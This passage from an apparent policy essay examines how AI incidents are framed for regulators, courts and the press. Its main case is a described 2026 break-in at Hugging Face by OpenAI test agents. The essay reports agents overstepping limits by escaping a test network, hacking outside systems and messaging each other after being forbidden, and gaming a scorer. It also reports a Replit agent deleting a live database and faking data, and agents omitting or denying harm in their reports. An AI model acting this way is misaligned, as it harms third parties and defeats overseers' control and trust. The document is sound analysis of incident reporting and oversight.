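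OpenAI's reply to California two weeks later came close to what they had predicted. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports its spokesman's response that the company had worked to address "misaligned model activity" and that the suit singled OpenAI out for a challenge every major AI lab had identified. This argument is risky in court because, if every major lab knew about the problem, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the result.

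The complaint also shows that studying a model's behaviour can help the case against its developer. California alleges that OpenAI built models that "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and try to deceive the systems that monitor them. Bonta needs these claims about misalignment to show that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, because a company that knows of a danger has less excuse for failing to take precautions. Nguyen and colleagues are right that an inquiry shouldn't stop at the model, but one that ignored the model would miss some of the best evidence against the company.

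Blaming the machine outright has already failed as a defence in at least one small case. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". A company that says "our model was misaligned" is making a subtler defence, because it accepts that the model is its own and disputes only whether it could have known about the misalignment.

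### What counts as a reportable incident

How a law defines an incident can determine whether officials hear of it. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all require developers of advanced models to report incidents, but they define a reportable incident differently.

| Law | What developers must report | What the definition turns on | Does the July intrusion count? |
|---|---|---|---|
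| EU AI Act | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental-rights law | Harm | Doubtful |
| California's SB 53 | Deaths or injuries from loss of control or tampering with a model; catastrophic harm; or a model that deceives its developer to evade controls | Mostly harm, with one test of behaviour | Arguable |
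| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025 | Critical harm, or events such as autonomous behaviour or failed controls that show a greater risk of it | Behaviour and the state of the controls | Probably |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Large-scale harm, resisting shutdown, concealment or loss of control, outside testing | Mostly behaviour | Doubtful |

An event counts as a serious incident under the EU Act only if an AI system directly or indirectly causes one of the listed harms. The intrusion caused no deaths and did not disrupt a power grid. A regulator could argue that it seriously harmed Hugging Face's property, or breached privacy law if the stolen data included personal information, but neither claim is obvious. The Act also exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market, which may exclude the internal research model. The EU's voluntary code of practice,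 which OpenAI signed, fits better because it asks developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days.

It is debatable whether California's law would apply. Most of its definition covers only incidents involving death, injury or catastrophe. The exception is a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law excludes evaluations designed to produce that behaviour. ExploitGym was designed to make agents hack an assigned program, not evade OpenAI's controls, so this exclusion probably doesn't apply. But Wijk and colleagues found that when agents reasoned about falsifying records, the aim was to fool an automated scorer, and lawyers could argue over whether a scorer counts as a control.

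The original New York text fits the intrusion most easily. It covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, if the event showed a greater risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Developers had 72 hours to report. OpenAI found on 5 July that agents had taken administrator control of its package service. If that showed a greater risk, the report would have been due on 8 July, two days before the agents broke into Hugging Face, whereas a definition requiring actual harm could not have led to a report that early.

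New York never applied that version. The governor signed the Act in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, and the amended Act takes effect in January 2027.

None of the four definitions depends on whether the operator was careless. The New York text came closest, because it referred to failed controls, which are often the operator's fault. Leaving carelessness out makes sense for a reporting rule, since a company that had to judge itself negligent before reporting would rarely report. The inquiry that follows is a better place to judge carelessness.

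Federal law required no report in July. On 9 October, a White House task force told AI companies that they must disclose and fix such incidents, but it named no penalty for companies that don't, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

### Whether the frame or the event drove the response

The word "escape" is not enough to make governments act. In April, Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had broken out of a sandbox and reached the internet. IAPS points out that a simulated user had told the model to break out, and that it did not go on to hack anyone else. The incident was easy to describe as an escape, but it led to nothing like the inquiries that followed the July intrusion.

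The government took its toughest step in June, when it made Anthropic withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models because it was concerned about how well they could hack. That decision also did not depend on a model having escaped.

Harm to an outside company explains the difference between April and July better than wording does, but it does not explain why OpenAI attracted most of the letters and the California lawsuit. About a week after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced three incidents of its own. Its agents had left a test environment and entered the systems of three companies, as Elmira recounts in *When AI Escapes*. Only days later, the 15 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and did not mention Anthropic. Lieu did cite "unauthorized hacks of other companies" in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026), and the FTC later sent its demands to Anthropic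 too.

Publicity is a likely reason for the gap. The Hugging Face intrusion began as a mystery and turned out to have a famous culprit. Anthropic's announcement came second and had neither. Journalists could have written "escape" about either company, so the word can't explain the difference.

Who the victim is may also matter. In October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had filed 20 visa applications through a public web form. The department had not processed any of them, and the model had not compromised any government system. Yet the White House announced its reporting rule the next day, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The response was one of the fastest of the year, and it was accompanied by operator-failure language. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan,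 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

Many officials also had plans ready, including the Kill Switch Act and Blumenthal's audit bill. Florida had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT on 1 June, and its complaint already included a public nuisance claim, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Hawley didn't begin his inquiry until September, just after several AI researchers had publicly warned about human extinction. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) linked the inquiry to those warnings, which he quoted in his letter.

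The cases are too few and too different to measure how much each of these causes contributed. But harm to outsiders, publicity and existing plans explain who acted and when, with little need for the escape frame. The frame may have done more to persuade people, by making an old proposal seem urgent.

Officials also seem to describe AI incidents in the way that suits the remedy they want. On 24 September Bonta joined 24 other attorneys general in urging Congress to regulate advanced AI. His office said that OpenAI's models "broke out of their testing environments", and Bonta added that "the call is coming from inside the house", a line from horror films. Less than eight weeks later, when he sued OpenAI, he dismissed talk of rogue AI as science fiction. Fear of AI may help persuade Congress to pass a law, but a plaintiff suing a company has to argue that the company could have acted differently.

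## What the records of AI incidents show about their causes

Officials may choose a frame to suit a remedy, but each frame also implies a cause, such as an attacker in the case of war or an AI that got past a barrier in the case of escape. Records of past incidents give some idea of how often either was involved.

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) used a method they call ROGUE-AI to collect 253 reports of incidents involving AI agents that first became public between January 2025 and October 2026. They then had AI agents compare each report with the most detailed source the agents could open, such as a company's post-mortem or the victim's own account.

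### How far to trust the reports

The better sources confirmed 168 of the reports without changes. Another 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two contradicted their sources. News about AI agents therefore usually describes the basic event correctly, though nearly a third of these reports contained an error. Many of the better sources came from the companies involved, and this kind of check can't detect what a company leaves out.

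One of the two contradicted reports came from Sweden. In October 2026 the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that a production company had let an AI agent into its server, where the agent deleted the finished second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The premiere was a month away. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* ("TV4 postpones premiere"; Örn, 2026) repeated the claim as fact, and its headline ended "whole season deleted by AI agent". The broadcaster, TV4, had confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and said it knew nothing about an AI. On the same day, Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) more carefully phrased the claim as a question.

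TV4 then investigated and concluded that human error had deleted the show, with no AI involved, and that a backup had failed. On 15 October, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* still blamed the agent in its title and opening sentence, although the article also reported that TV4 had found "the human factor" responsible. Four days later, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) put the denial first.

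TV4 was investigating a loss on its own programme, so its finding isn't independent. It is still better evidence than the original story, which relied on unnamed sources. The failed backup would have been a human problem even if an agent had deleted the files.

### Mistakes outnumber attacks

Wang and colleagues narrowed their list to 199 verified incidents in which an action the agent chose led to the harm. In 72 of these, the harm happened in real use rather than in a test or demonstration, and 62 of the 72 involved no attacker. Typically, the agent was doing its task and missed an ordinary hazard.

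The most common harm was lost data, in 32 of the 72 cases. In 23, the agent acted on the wrong thing, such as the wrong database, account or amount. One agent gave away about $441,000 in cryptocurrency after getting a unit wrong. In 21 cases, the agent took a drastic step that an organisation would normally require a person to approve. Only 10 cases involved what Wang and colleagues call goal overreach, a category that includes escaping from a sandbox.

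The attack frame fits about one in seven of these real-world incidents, and the escape frame probably fits about as many. Most of the others were accidents in that nobody intended the harm, though the labels don't show whether an operator was careless.

Incidents outside real use look very different. Security researchers demonstrated 89 of the 199 incidents, and 88 of those involved an adversary, as expected from people whose job is to find ways to attack products. Of the 30 incidents in AI companies' own tests, 21 involved goal overreach. Someone who reads mostly security research could easily come to see AI incidents as attacks, and a reader of mostly company test reports could come to see them as escapes.

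Wang and colleagues' figure of 62 out of 72 excludes incidents in which the agent's owner was malicious, so a ransomware operation such as JadePuffer would not count. Their result shows that outsiders seldom caused the harm by turning somebody else's agent against its user, but not that criminals seldom use agents of their own.

AI models also assigned the labels. Another model relabelled the 72 cases, and in 66 of them it agreed with the original label on whether there was an attacker. Even if all six disagreements were attacks that the original labels had missed, 56 cases would still have had no attacker.

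### The Replit database

The best-known deletion happened in July 2025, when a coding agent made by the software company Replit wiped the live database of SaaStr, a business run by Jason Lemkin. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the software, and had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent acted against these instructions, but the report that Wang and colleagues worked from also blamed the system's setup, because the agent's development work and the live site shared one database.

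To test that explanation, Wang and colleagues rebuilt the situation offline. A user asks an agent to fix a broken search feature during a code freeze. The project's tests use the live database and recreate one of its tables each time they run, so an agent that runs the tests to check its work erases 1,206 records. To remove the suspected cause, they also built a control that is identical except that its tests use a temporary database. Agents erased the live records in about half of the sessions where the tests used the live database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

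For a given model, the effect of the hazard is

τ = P(harm | hazard present) − P(harm | hazard removed).

The two copies differ only in whether the researchers included the hazard, so the difference in their rates of harm measures how much the hazard adds. A high rate in both would have meant that the task itself was the problem.

Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 AI incidents. Agents based on five current models caused the reported harm in 18 to 33 percent of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1 percent of control sessions without it. One model, GPT-5.6-luna, did so in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard and in 1 of 549 control sessions.

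They also report reproducing the harm in 89 percent of the replications, but this figure is generous. A replication counts if even one session caused harm. The five current models caused harm in 57 of the 108 replications during the main runs, and the difference from the control was statistically significant in 32. Another 39 reproduced the harm only after the researchers tried older or weaker models, gave the agents more turns or restored details of the original product. These later results show that the reported mistakes were possible, but current models no longer make many of them.

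A successful replication also can't prove what happened in the original case, because Wang and colleagues had no access to the companies' logs. It shows that the suspected cause is enough to produce the harm, which can still change how an incident looks. In September 2026 the Australian government began investigating after an OpenAI agent got into government health portals, and The Guardian reported in a headline that the agent had "hacked" a healthcare database. In the replication, agents entered the restricted part of a similar portal by using a login saved in the browser. They did this in 14 of 15 sessions and in none of the 30 control sessions. Entering without permission may still be hacking, but removing saved logins is a different remedy from strengthening the portal's defenses.

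The circumstances mattered much more than the choice of model. Differences between replications explained 75 percent of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained only 2 percent. This favours the operator-failure frame, since people decide whether an agent's tests can reach live data. But the 2 percent is an average over many situations, and the model can matter a lot in a particular case. GPT-5.6-luna never erased the Replit records in 66 attempts. When Wang and colleagues ran the same test with two finished coding products, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, both stopped to ask for permission.

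### What "no attacker" leaves open

An agent can behave dangerously without anyone attacking it. Wang and colleagues took 208 harmful sessions, returned to the first harmful step in each, and let the model choose again with one detail changed. In 63 sessions, removing the task's request for the step, or the pressure to take it, at least halved the harm. In 53, a warning about the hazard had the same effect whether it came early or late, which suggests the agent had never noticed the danger. But in 42 sessions the agent kept causing harm whatever the researchers changed, even when the warning came immediately before the step.

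It is also hard to guess which precautions will work. On the incidents that each model repeated most often, harm still occurred in 67 to 80 percent of sessions when the user's message restated the rule. A note naming the hazard and its consequence, such as that the tests would erase the live database, worked better. With it, harm occurred in 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but in as many as 62 percent for other models. In a separate set of tests, no harm occurred when a simulated user had to approve risky actions.

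Another experiment examined how the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion began to cooperate. Wang and colleagues put 70 agents in separate containers and gave half of them tasks they couldn't finish without a missing key. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of those 35 agents posted requests for help. When it listed a read-only server instead, none did. In a larger run, the researchers forbade agents to message one another, but 39 of the 50 without a key posted anyway. That run included a sentence about scoring that was not in the original reports, and the sentence may have encouraged them to post. Such behaviour isn't harmless just because no outsider caused it.

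Agents' own accounts of incidents were also unreliable. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions, agents based on Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in their final message.

### CSET's six mechanisms

A wider collection of incidents suggests a similar conclusion. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied AI systems of all kinds, not just agents, using the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit record of harm and near misses. Hoffmann distinguishes three intentional and three unintentional mechanisms of harm.

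| Mechanism | How the harm happens | Example | Closest frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design (intentional) | The developer builds the system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images | Attack, by people |
| AI misuse (intentional) | A user turns the system to a harmful purpose | State-backed hackers using ChatGPT for phishing | Attack, by people |
| Attacks on AI systems (intentional) | Somebody tampers with the system | Prompts that get round a chatbot's safeguards | Attack, by people |
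| AI failure (unintentional) | The system makes errors or gives biased results | An Arkansas algorithm that wrongly calculated disabled people's care hours | Accident or operator failure |
| Failure of human oversight (unintentional) | People don't catch or overrule the errors | British visa cancellations based on flawed voice recognition | Operator failure |
| Integration harm (unintentional) | A working system has bad effects where people use it | Starbucks scheduling software that gave staff erratic hours | Operator failure |

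The British case shows how the mechanisms can combine. A testing company used voice recognition to catch people who sat English tests for others, and the software flagged 97 percent of recordings as suspicious. Human reviewers should have seen that something was wrong, but they declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas and began deportations.

Hoffmann applied the six categories to 200 randomly chosen incidents and concluded that most harm was unintentional. AI failure contributed to 89 of the incidents. Another 48 involved intentional harm, but there was too little information to tell whether the developer or the user intended it. Since at least 24 percent of the sample involved intentional harm, attack language is often accurate when it refers to people.

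Hoffmann counted unclear cases as unintentional unless there was evidence otherwise, and acknowledged that some of these may involve negligence or even reckless disregard of obvious danger. The "unintentional" category is therefore as ambiguous as the word "accident" and can't show how often operators were blameless.

None of the six mechanisms in Hoffmann's study is an escape, though an agent that left its sandbox would probably count as an AI failure. The lack of a separate escape category may reflect the study's date more than the risk, because the study came out nine months before the Hugging Face intrusion.

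### From headlines to databases

People who study AI incidents depend on records, and those records can repeat the wording of news reports. The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents with AI-generated summaries of news coverage. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* uses both the escape and attack frames in its title. Its summary says that models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic attacked outside platforms, "notably Hugging Face". A reader could easily conclude that all three companies' models had broken into Hugging Face, when only OpenAI's had.

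OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) includes a generated explanation for listing the event, which starts by noting that the article "explicitly mentions a rogue AI agent", so a journalist's choice of adjective became part of the reason for the entry. The OECD's monitor has at least five more entries on the same intrusion, including *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), so anyone counting entries would count one intrusion at least six times. By contrast, the AI Incident Database had gathered 12 reports under a single incident number, with a named editor and a list of "alleged" AI systems.

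OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes a tool that ignored instructions, deleted data and covered up the error, but it doesn't mention the shared database. A regulator who relied on that summary would miss the cause that Wang and colleagues tested. The OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's information as its official view or that of its members, but this warning doesn't supply the missing facts.

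### Common incidents and dangerous ones

No collection of public reports is a random sample. Hoffmann notes that the AI Incident Database depends on journalists, who favour striking events and current controversies, so harm from software that works as intended probably gets too little attention. Some harms, such as the effects of AI companions on relationships, rarely appear as separate incidents.

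How much could this distort the finding that most incidents had no attacker? Let r₀ be the chance that an incident without an attacker becomes public, and r₁ the chance for one with an attacker. Then

recorded ratio = true ratio × r₀ / r₁.

The records contain 62 incidents without an attacker and 10 with one. If the two kinds were equally common, those without an attacker would have to be about six times as likely to become public. Some bias in that direction is plausible, because a victim may never notice a quiet theft, while a user whose database disappears will complain. But security companies have good reasons to publicise attacks. A sixfold bias seems unlikely, though nobody has measured its actual size.

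A larger problem is that the most common incidents may not be the most dangerous. IAPS calls the Hugging Face intrusion the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved party's systems from start to finish. One such case hardly affects the totals when dozens of others involve deleted files, yet it may matter more for predicting what stronger models could do. Hoffmann's conclusion that harm has so far been only weakly related to a model's capabilities is a poor guide to future risk, because records of past harm can't include harm that only a more capable model could cause.

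### What would justify "loss of control"

Many writers use "loss of control" for cases where people can no longer constrain or oversee an AI. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that such accounts rarely explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not already certain to be met, and to achieve them reliably. Under this definition, people can lose control without an AI gaining it, and the AI need not be very capable.

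Chin and colleagues identify four things that control requires. Each points to evidence that an investigator could look for.

| What control requires | How it can fail | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and changing goals | People can't choose a new goal or abandon an old one | Attempts to change or cancel the task that had no effect |
| A working loop of sensing, deciding and acting | Nobody notices the problem, or nobody responds in time | Alerts, decisions and the times between them |
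| Enough capacity to deal with disturbances | The available controls are too weak, slow or narrow | Attempts to stop the system, and their results |
| Goals that fit together | Part of the system works against the overall goal | Instructions compared with what the agent did |

The definition of loss of control is very broad. When TV4 lost its finished season, it could no longer meet its launch date, although it had found no AI involvement. Calling an incident an AI loss of control therefore requires evidence that an AI contributed, as well as evidence that people failed to get what they wanted.

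The Replit deletion was a single failure of Lemkin's instructions and might have been a fluke. Wang and colleagues found high rates of harm after restating the rules, which is stronger evidence that users can't rely on written rules alone to control an agent with access to live data. But the tests with an approval step suggest that people can keep control by other means.

Chin and colleagues add that whether control has been lost depends on who is supposed to have it and at what level. A user may lose control of an agent that its developer can still switch off, just as OpenAI lost control of part of its test network in July 2026 but later shut the models down. They also cite a proposal by Stix and colleagues to judge loss of control by its severity and persistence. The Replit deletion was severe for one business but soon over. An agent that kept getting back into a system after its operator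 had shut it out would fit the label better, even if it had done little damage so far.

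## How to describe an AI incident so that overseers can act on it

A regulator, legislative committee or court can do little with a label such as "loss of control" until it knows what happened. An overseer needs answers to seven questions:

1. What did people tell the system to do?
2. What did it do?
3. Which safeguards were off, and who decided that?
4. Which barrier failed?
5. What warnings did people see, and when?
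6. Who suffered harm, and how much?
7. What could happen again?

What overseers should do depends on how the incident happened and whether it could happen elsewhere. If somebody told an agent to break into a company, the police should probably investigate. A failed barrier needs repair, while an ignored warning may be evidence of negligence. If the same thing could happen elsewhere, other companies need to act too.

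After the Hugging Face intrusion, 29 House members asked OpenAI most of these questions in a letter of 10 August 2026, which Rep. Casar's office published. They asked when the agents had reached the internet, whether anyone had warned the company, and when it could have stopped them. They also asked what the agents' objective was and why the agents had acquired it.

METR, the AI evaluator, wants investigators to spend more time on agents' objectives. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR would ask how the agents' reasoning changed during an incident, whether they would have done something worse under other conditions, and whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour. These questions matter for prevention because replacing a careless manager would not by itself stop a model from looking for ways to cheat.

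### One intrusion in five versions

Each of these short accounts of the July intrusion uses one frame. The wording is fictional, but the events are real.

- Attack: "AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Using exposed login credentials, the attackers ran commands on 41 of its servers and took four private code repositories. Hugging Face drove them out on 13 July and alerted law enforcement. Other companies should prepare for similar attacks."
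- Escape: "AI models escaped from a closed test environment at OpenAI in July 2026. They found a way onto the internet that their keepers had not known about, and within days they had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI has since locked up the most dangerous model. Companies need stronger containment for models this capable."
- Accident: "A cybersecurity test at OpenAI had unintended effects on another company in July 2026. An unknown flaw in a software package service gave AI models access to the internet, and some of them entered Hugging Face's systems. Nobody at OpenAI meant this to happen. The company has since changed its procedures."
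- Operator failure: "OpenAI turned off its filters against dangerous hacking for a test in July 2026. One of its teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission in May, and staff let testing continue after an alert in June. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, although agents had recently taken over part of its test network. By 11 July its models were inside Hugging Face."

| Does the account say... | Attack | Escape | Accident | Operator failure |
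|---|---|---|---|---|
| what people told the agents to do? | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| what the agents did? | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| which safeguards were off, and who decided? | No | No | No | Yes |
| which barrier failed? | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| what warnings people saw, and when? | No | No | No | Yes |
| who suffered harm, and how much? | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
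| what could happen again? | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |

A writer who thinks of the event as an attack has little reason to look for the warnings at OpenAI, though a longer account could mention them.

Someone who read only the attack version would probably assume, wrongly, that an enemy had sent the agents. The escape version mentions OpenAI as the place the models left and the company that locked one up afterwards, but omits the company's decision to keep testing. The accident version's statement that "nobody at OpenAI meant this to happen" is true, but it leaves open whether anybody was at fault.

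The less obvious gap in the operator-failure version is that it doesn't explain why the agents went looking for the internet. OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July closed the routes that staff knew about, but agents stuck on impossible tasks had found another by 8 July. Without that explanation, a reader might expect the repairs to have solved the problem.

Overseers can make up for some of these gaps by mixing frames. On 31 July, the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI about models "escaping a testing environment and autonomously attacking Hugging Face". In the next sentence, they objected that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect and stop this as it happened. The letter is on the website of the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats.

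A fifth version can answer all seven questions, though it needs more space:

> In July 2026 OpenAI told AI agents to hack a set of test programs, each through one specified flaw. To measure the most its models could do, it had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck tried to fool the test's scorer instead. Without instructions from OpenAI, they reached the internet through an unknown flaw in its package service and broke into Hugging Face to look for clues about the scorer. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories, credentials and some internal data. One of OpenAI's teams had seen agents reach the internet in May, a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, and by 5 July staff knew that agents had taken over the package service. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted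 the tests on 7 July. Similar agents could do this again wherever they have an impossible task, a route to other systems and nobody watching closely.

This version gives the facts someone would need to decide whether OpenAI was negligent, without saying that it was. OpenAI is the subject of the sentences about its choices, and the agents are the subject of the sentences about their actions.

On 2 September, Rep. Casar's office complained that OpenAI had not released the exact task prompt or scoring incentives. House members also had not learned from OpenAI who had classified the models' level of risk, or whether the safeguards required at that level were in place before the test began.

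A headline can't include all this, but "OpenAI test agents broke into Hugging Face after earlier warnings" covers the main points in ten words. The German traffic-crash experiment suggests that the last three words matter most, because adding context shifted blame more than changing the grammatical subject did.

### Separating what is known from what is assumed

Early accounts also need to show which statements are still uncertain. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* sorts claims about the intrusion into four groups: confirmed, assessed, unknown and corrected. "Assessed" means a named source has given an interpretation and the evidence for it.

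Hugging Face could have used these labels in its first notice, on 16 July. The notice could have confirmed the unauthorised access, given the company's assessment that AI agents were responsible, and marked as "unknown" whose agents they were and whether anyone had sent them. It would not have needed to mention an "attacker", and Hugging Face would not have had to retract anything five days later.

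Dubach also separates access, modification and publication. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had distributed tampered software to its users, but the agents had obtained permission to make changes and had opened a credential store holding 136 keys. A reader told only about the lack of tampering, or only about the exposed keys, would misjudge the harm.

### The case for operational wording

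Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues for plain operational wording in laws and contracts. It recommends using verbs such as "detect", "classify" and "rank" for what a system does, and reserving "decide" for people and institutions whose acts have legal or practical effects. Instead of "AI verifies identity", a rule could state which contractor runs a face-matching program, who trained it, on what data, and what score counts as a match. An inspector could then test the program and know whom to hold responsible. FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) similarly advises campaigners to name the people involved at every stage.

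Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, object to many more words. They would drop "think", "mistake" and also "ignore", because only something that can pay attention can ignore anything. They quote the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that researchers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND". He called these names "wishful mnemonics" and suggested that researchers call such a part "G0034" instead, then see whether they could convince anyone that it understood something.

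Bender and Inie advise writers to say what people use a system to do. Glessmer (2026), who writes about university teaching, draws on a related paper by Inie, Zukerman and Bender, *De-anthropomorphizing "AI"*. Glessmer plans to replace "AI tools" with "AI products" as a reminder that companies sell them for profit. "Product" is accurate, but it also frames the system by drawing attention to the seller.

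Most of the July intrusion is easy to describe in operational terms. Agents sent requests, copied files and logged in with other people's credentials, and OpenAI restarted the tests. But Bender and Inie's advice doesn't work for the break-in, because nobody was using the agents to break into Hugging Face. Brookings holds that people, not AI systems, choose the objectives. OpenAI chose the test, but nobody there chose to have the agents fool the scorer. An account that covers only failed safeguards, as the term "AI model hazards" encourages, would also omit that the agents were trying to fool the scorer.

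### When "tried" is worth keeping

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended words such as "want" and "believe" as a practical way to predict what a complicated system will do. Someone taking this approach, which he called the intentional stance, treats the system as if it had beliefs and goals and works out what it would do if it acted on them rationally. In his example, the opponent of a chess program can guess its moves more easily by assuming that it "wants" to keep its queen safe than by tracing its code. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives this example and stresses that predicting moves this way doesn't imply that the program really wants anything.

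*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) applies the same idea to language models. A model has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by assuming it has that belief.

This suggests a test for any such word in an incident report: does it predict something that the mechanical description misses? Let M be the mechanical description, W the claim that contains the word, and R an event that somebody can later check. The word adds something if

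P(R | M, W) ≠ P(R | M),

and it deserves to stay if its predictions then turn out better than those from M alone.

One description of the July intrusion might be that agents took over the package service through a flaw in how it renewed login credentials, and that OpenAI then closed this route. That description gives overseers little reason to expect more trouble. Another is that the agents were trying to get a passing score on tasks they couldn't do. From this, overseers could predict that the agents would look for another route, and that the search would centre on the impossible tasks.

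Both predictions came true. By the figures in OpenAI's technical report, the 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of those on the agents' message board, so task for task they came up

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as often as the other 700.

This figure doesn't prove that the agents had a goal. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason longer were more likely to use the board, and perhaps an agent on a hard task runs longer and finds more things by chance.

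The agents' behaviour after they had worked out the flags is better evidence, because it is hard to explain without mentioning what they believed. The real scorer didn't check their method, so based only on a mechanical description of it, we would expect them to hand in their flags and stop. They kept going because they thought it did check. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents called those that had seen their own flag "poisoned" and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at theirs. OpenAI could test whether this belief explains the behaviour by telling agents that the scorer doesn't check their method and seeing whether they stop.

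Other human-sounding words do worse.

| Wording | What it predicts | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| The agents tried to get a passing score | When staff close one route, agents on impossible tasks look for another | They found one within about a day of the restart |
| The agents believed the scorer would check their method | Agents that have a flag keep working, and others avoid seeing theirs | Both happened |
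| The agents feared that staff would catch them | Agents disguise their reasoning as well as their actions | They showed little interest in disguising their reasoning |
| The agents wanted to be free | Agents copy themselves elsewhere or drop the test for other projects | No known copies, and their main projects concerned the scorer |

Sen. Blumenthal's office wrote that the agents showed "a concern about being caught". That description is fair if "caught" means caught by the scorer, but most readers will imagine agents hiding from people.

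The phrase "wanted to be free" could still prove accurate for some agents. House members asked OpenAI about a Reuters report that an agent had left notes on how other agents could free themselves from the company's internal constraints. Such notes would support the phrase only if the agents wanted that freedom for a purpose other than doing their tasks.

The description "tried to get a passing score" is also incomplete. OpenAI reported that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. A complete account therefore has to include that agents tended to help one another, even when this didn't improve their own scores.

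*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) points out that there are usually many ways to interpret one system as an agent. "They wanted to steal the answers" and "they wanted to understand the scorer" both explain the break-in. Early reports gave the first explanation, but only the second explains why agents that already had the answers carried on.

A language model's apparent beliefs change more easily than a person's. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that a change of context can alter them, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. OpenAI's models were far less likely to compromise infrastructure when given the instructions and software that customers get. An accurate report would therefore describe what the agents tried to do in the test, under the instructions they were given, rather than what the model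 "wants" in general.

### What air-accident investigators have

A well-chosen list of questions is useless to an overseer who can't get answers. Aviation has worked on this problem for decades. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an air-accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of a crash, and by law its conclusions can't be used in lawsuits for damages. Pilots and engineers therefore have less to fear from telling investigators about a mistake.

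An investigation that separates cause from blame can still name people's decisions as causes. Crash reports often cite a pilot's decision or a missed inspection, and courts and regulators can pursue the people responsible separately. Investigators taking this approach to an AI incident would examine both OpenAI's decision to restart the tests and the agents' reasoning, and neither would excuse the other.

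Investigators need independence and legal power. The NTSB is separate from the airlines, the manufacturers and the department that regulates them. It can demand records and testimony, and it controls its own reports.

Wijk and colleagues had access only at OpenAI's invitation. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards from May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own network. They could ask for data but not retrieve it themselves. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than a hundred passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version.

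The investigators took no payment, and OpenAI gave them much more data when they asked. But they knew that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and they acknowledge that this influenced some drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions. Even so, investigators who need a company's goodwill to get access are less independent than the NTSB.

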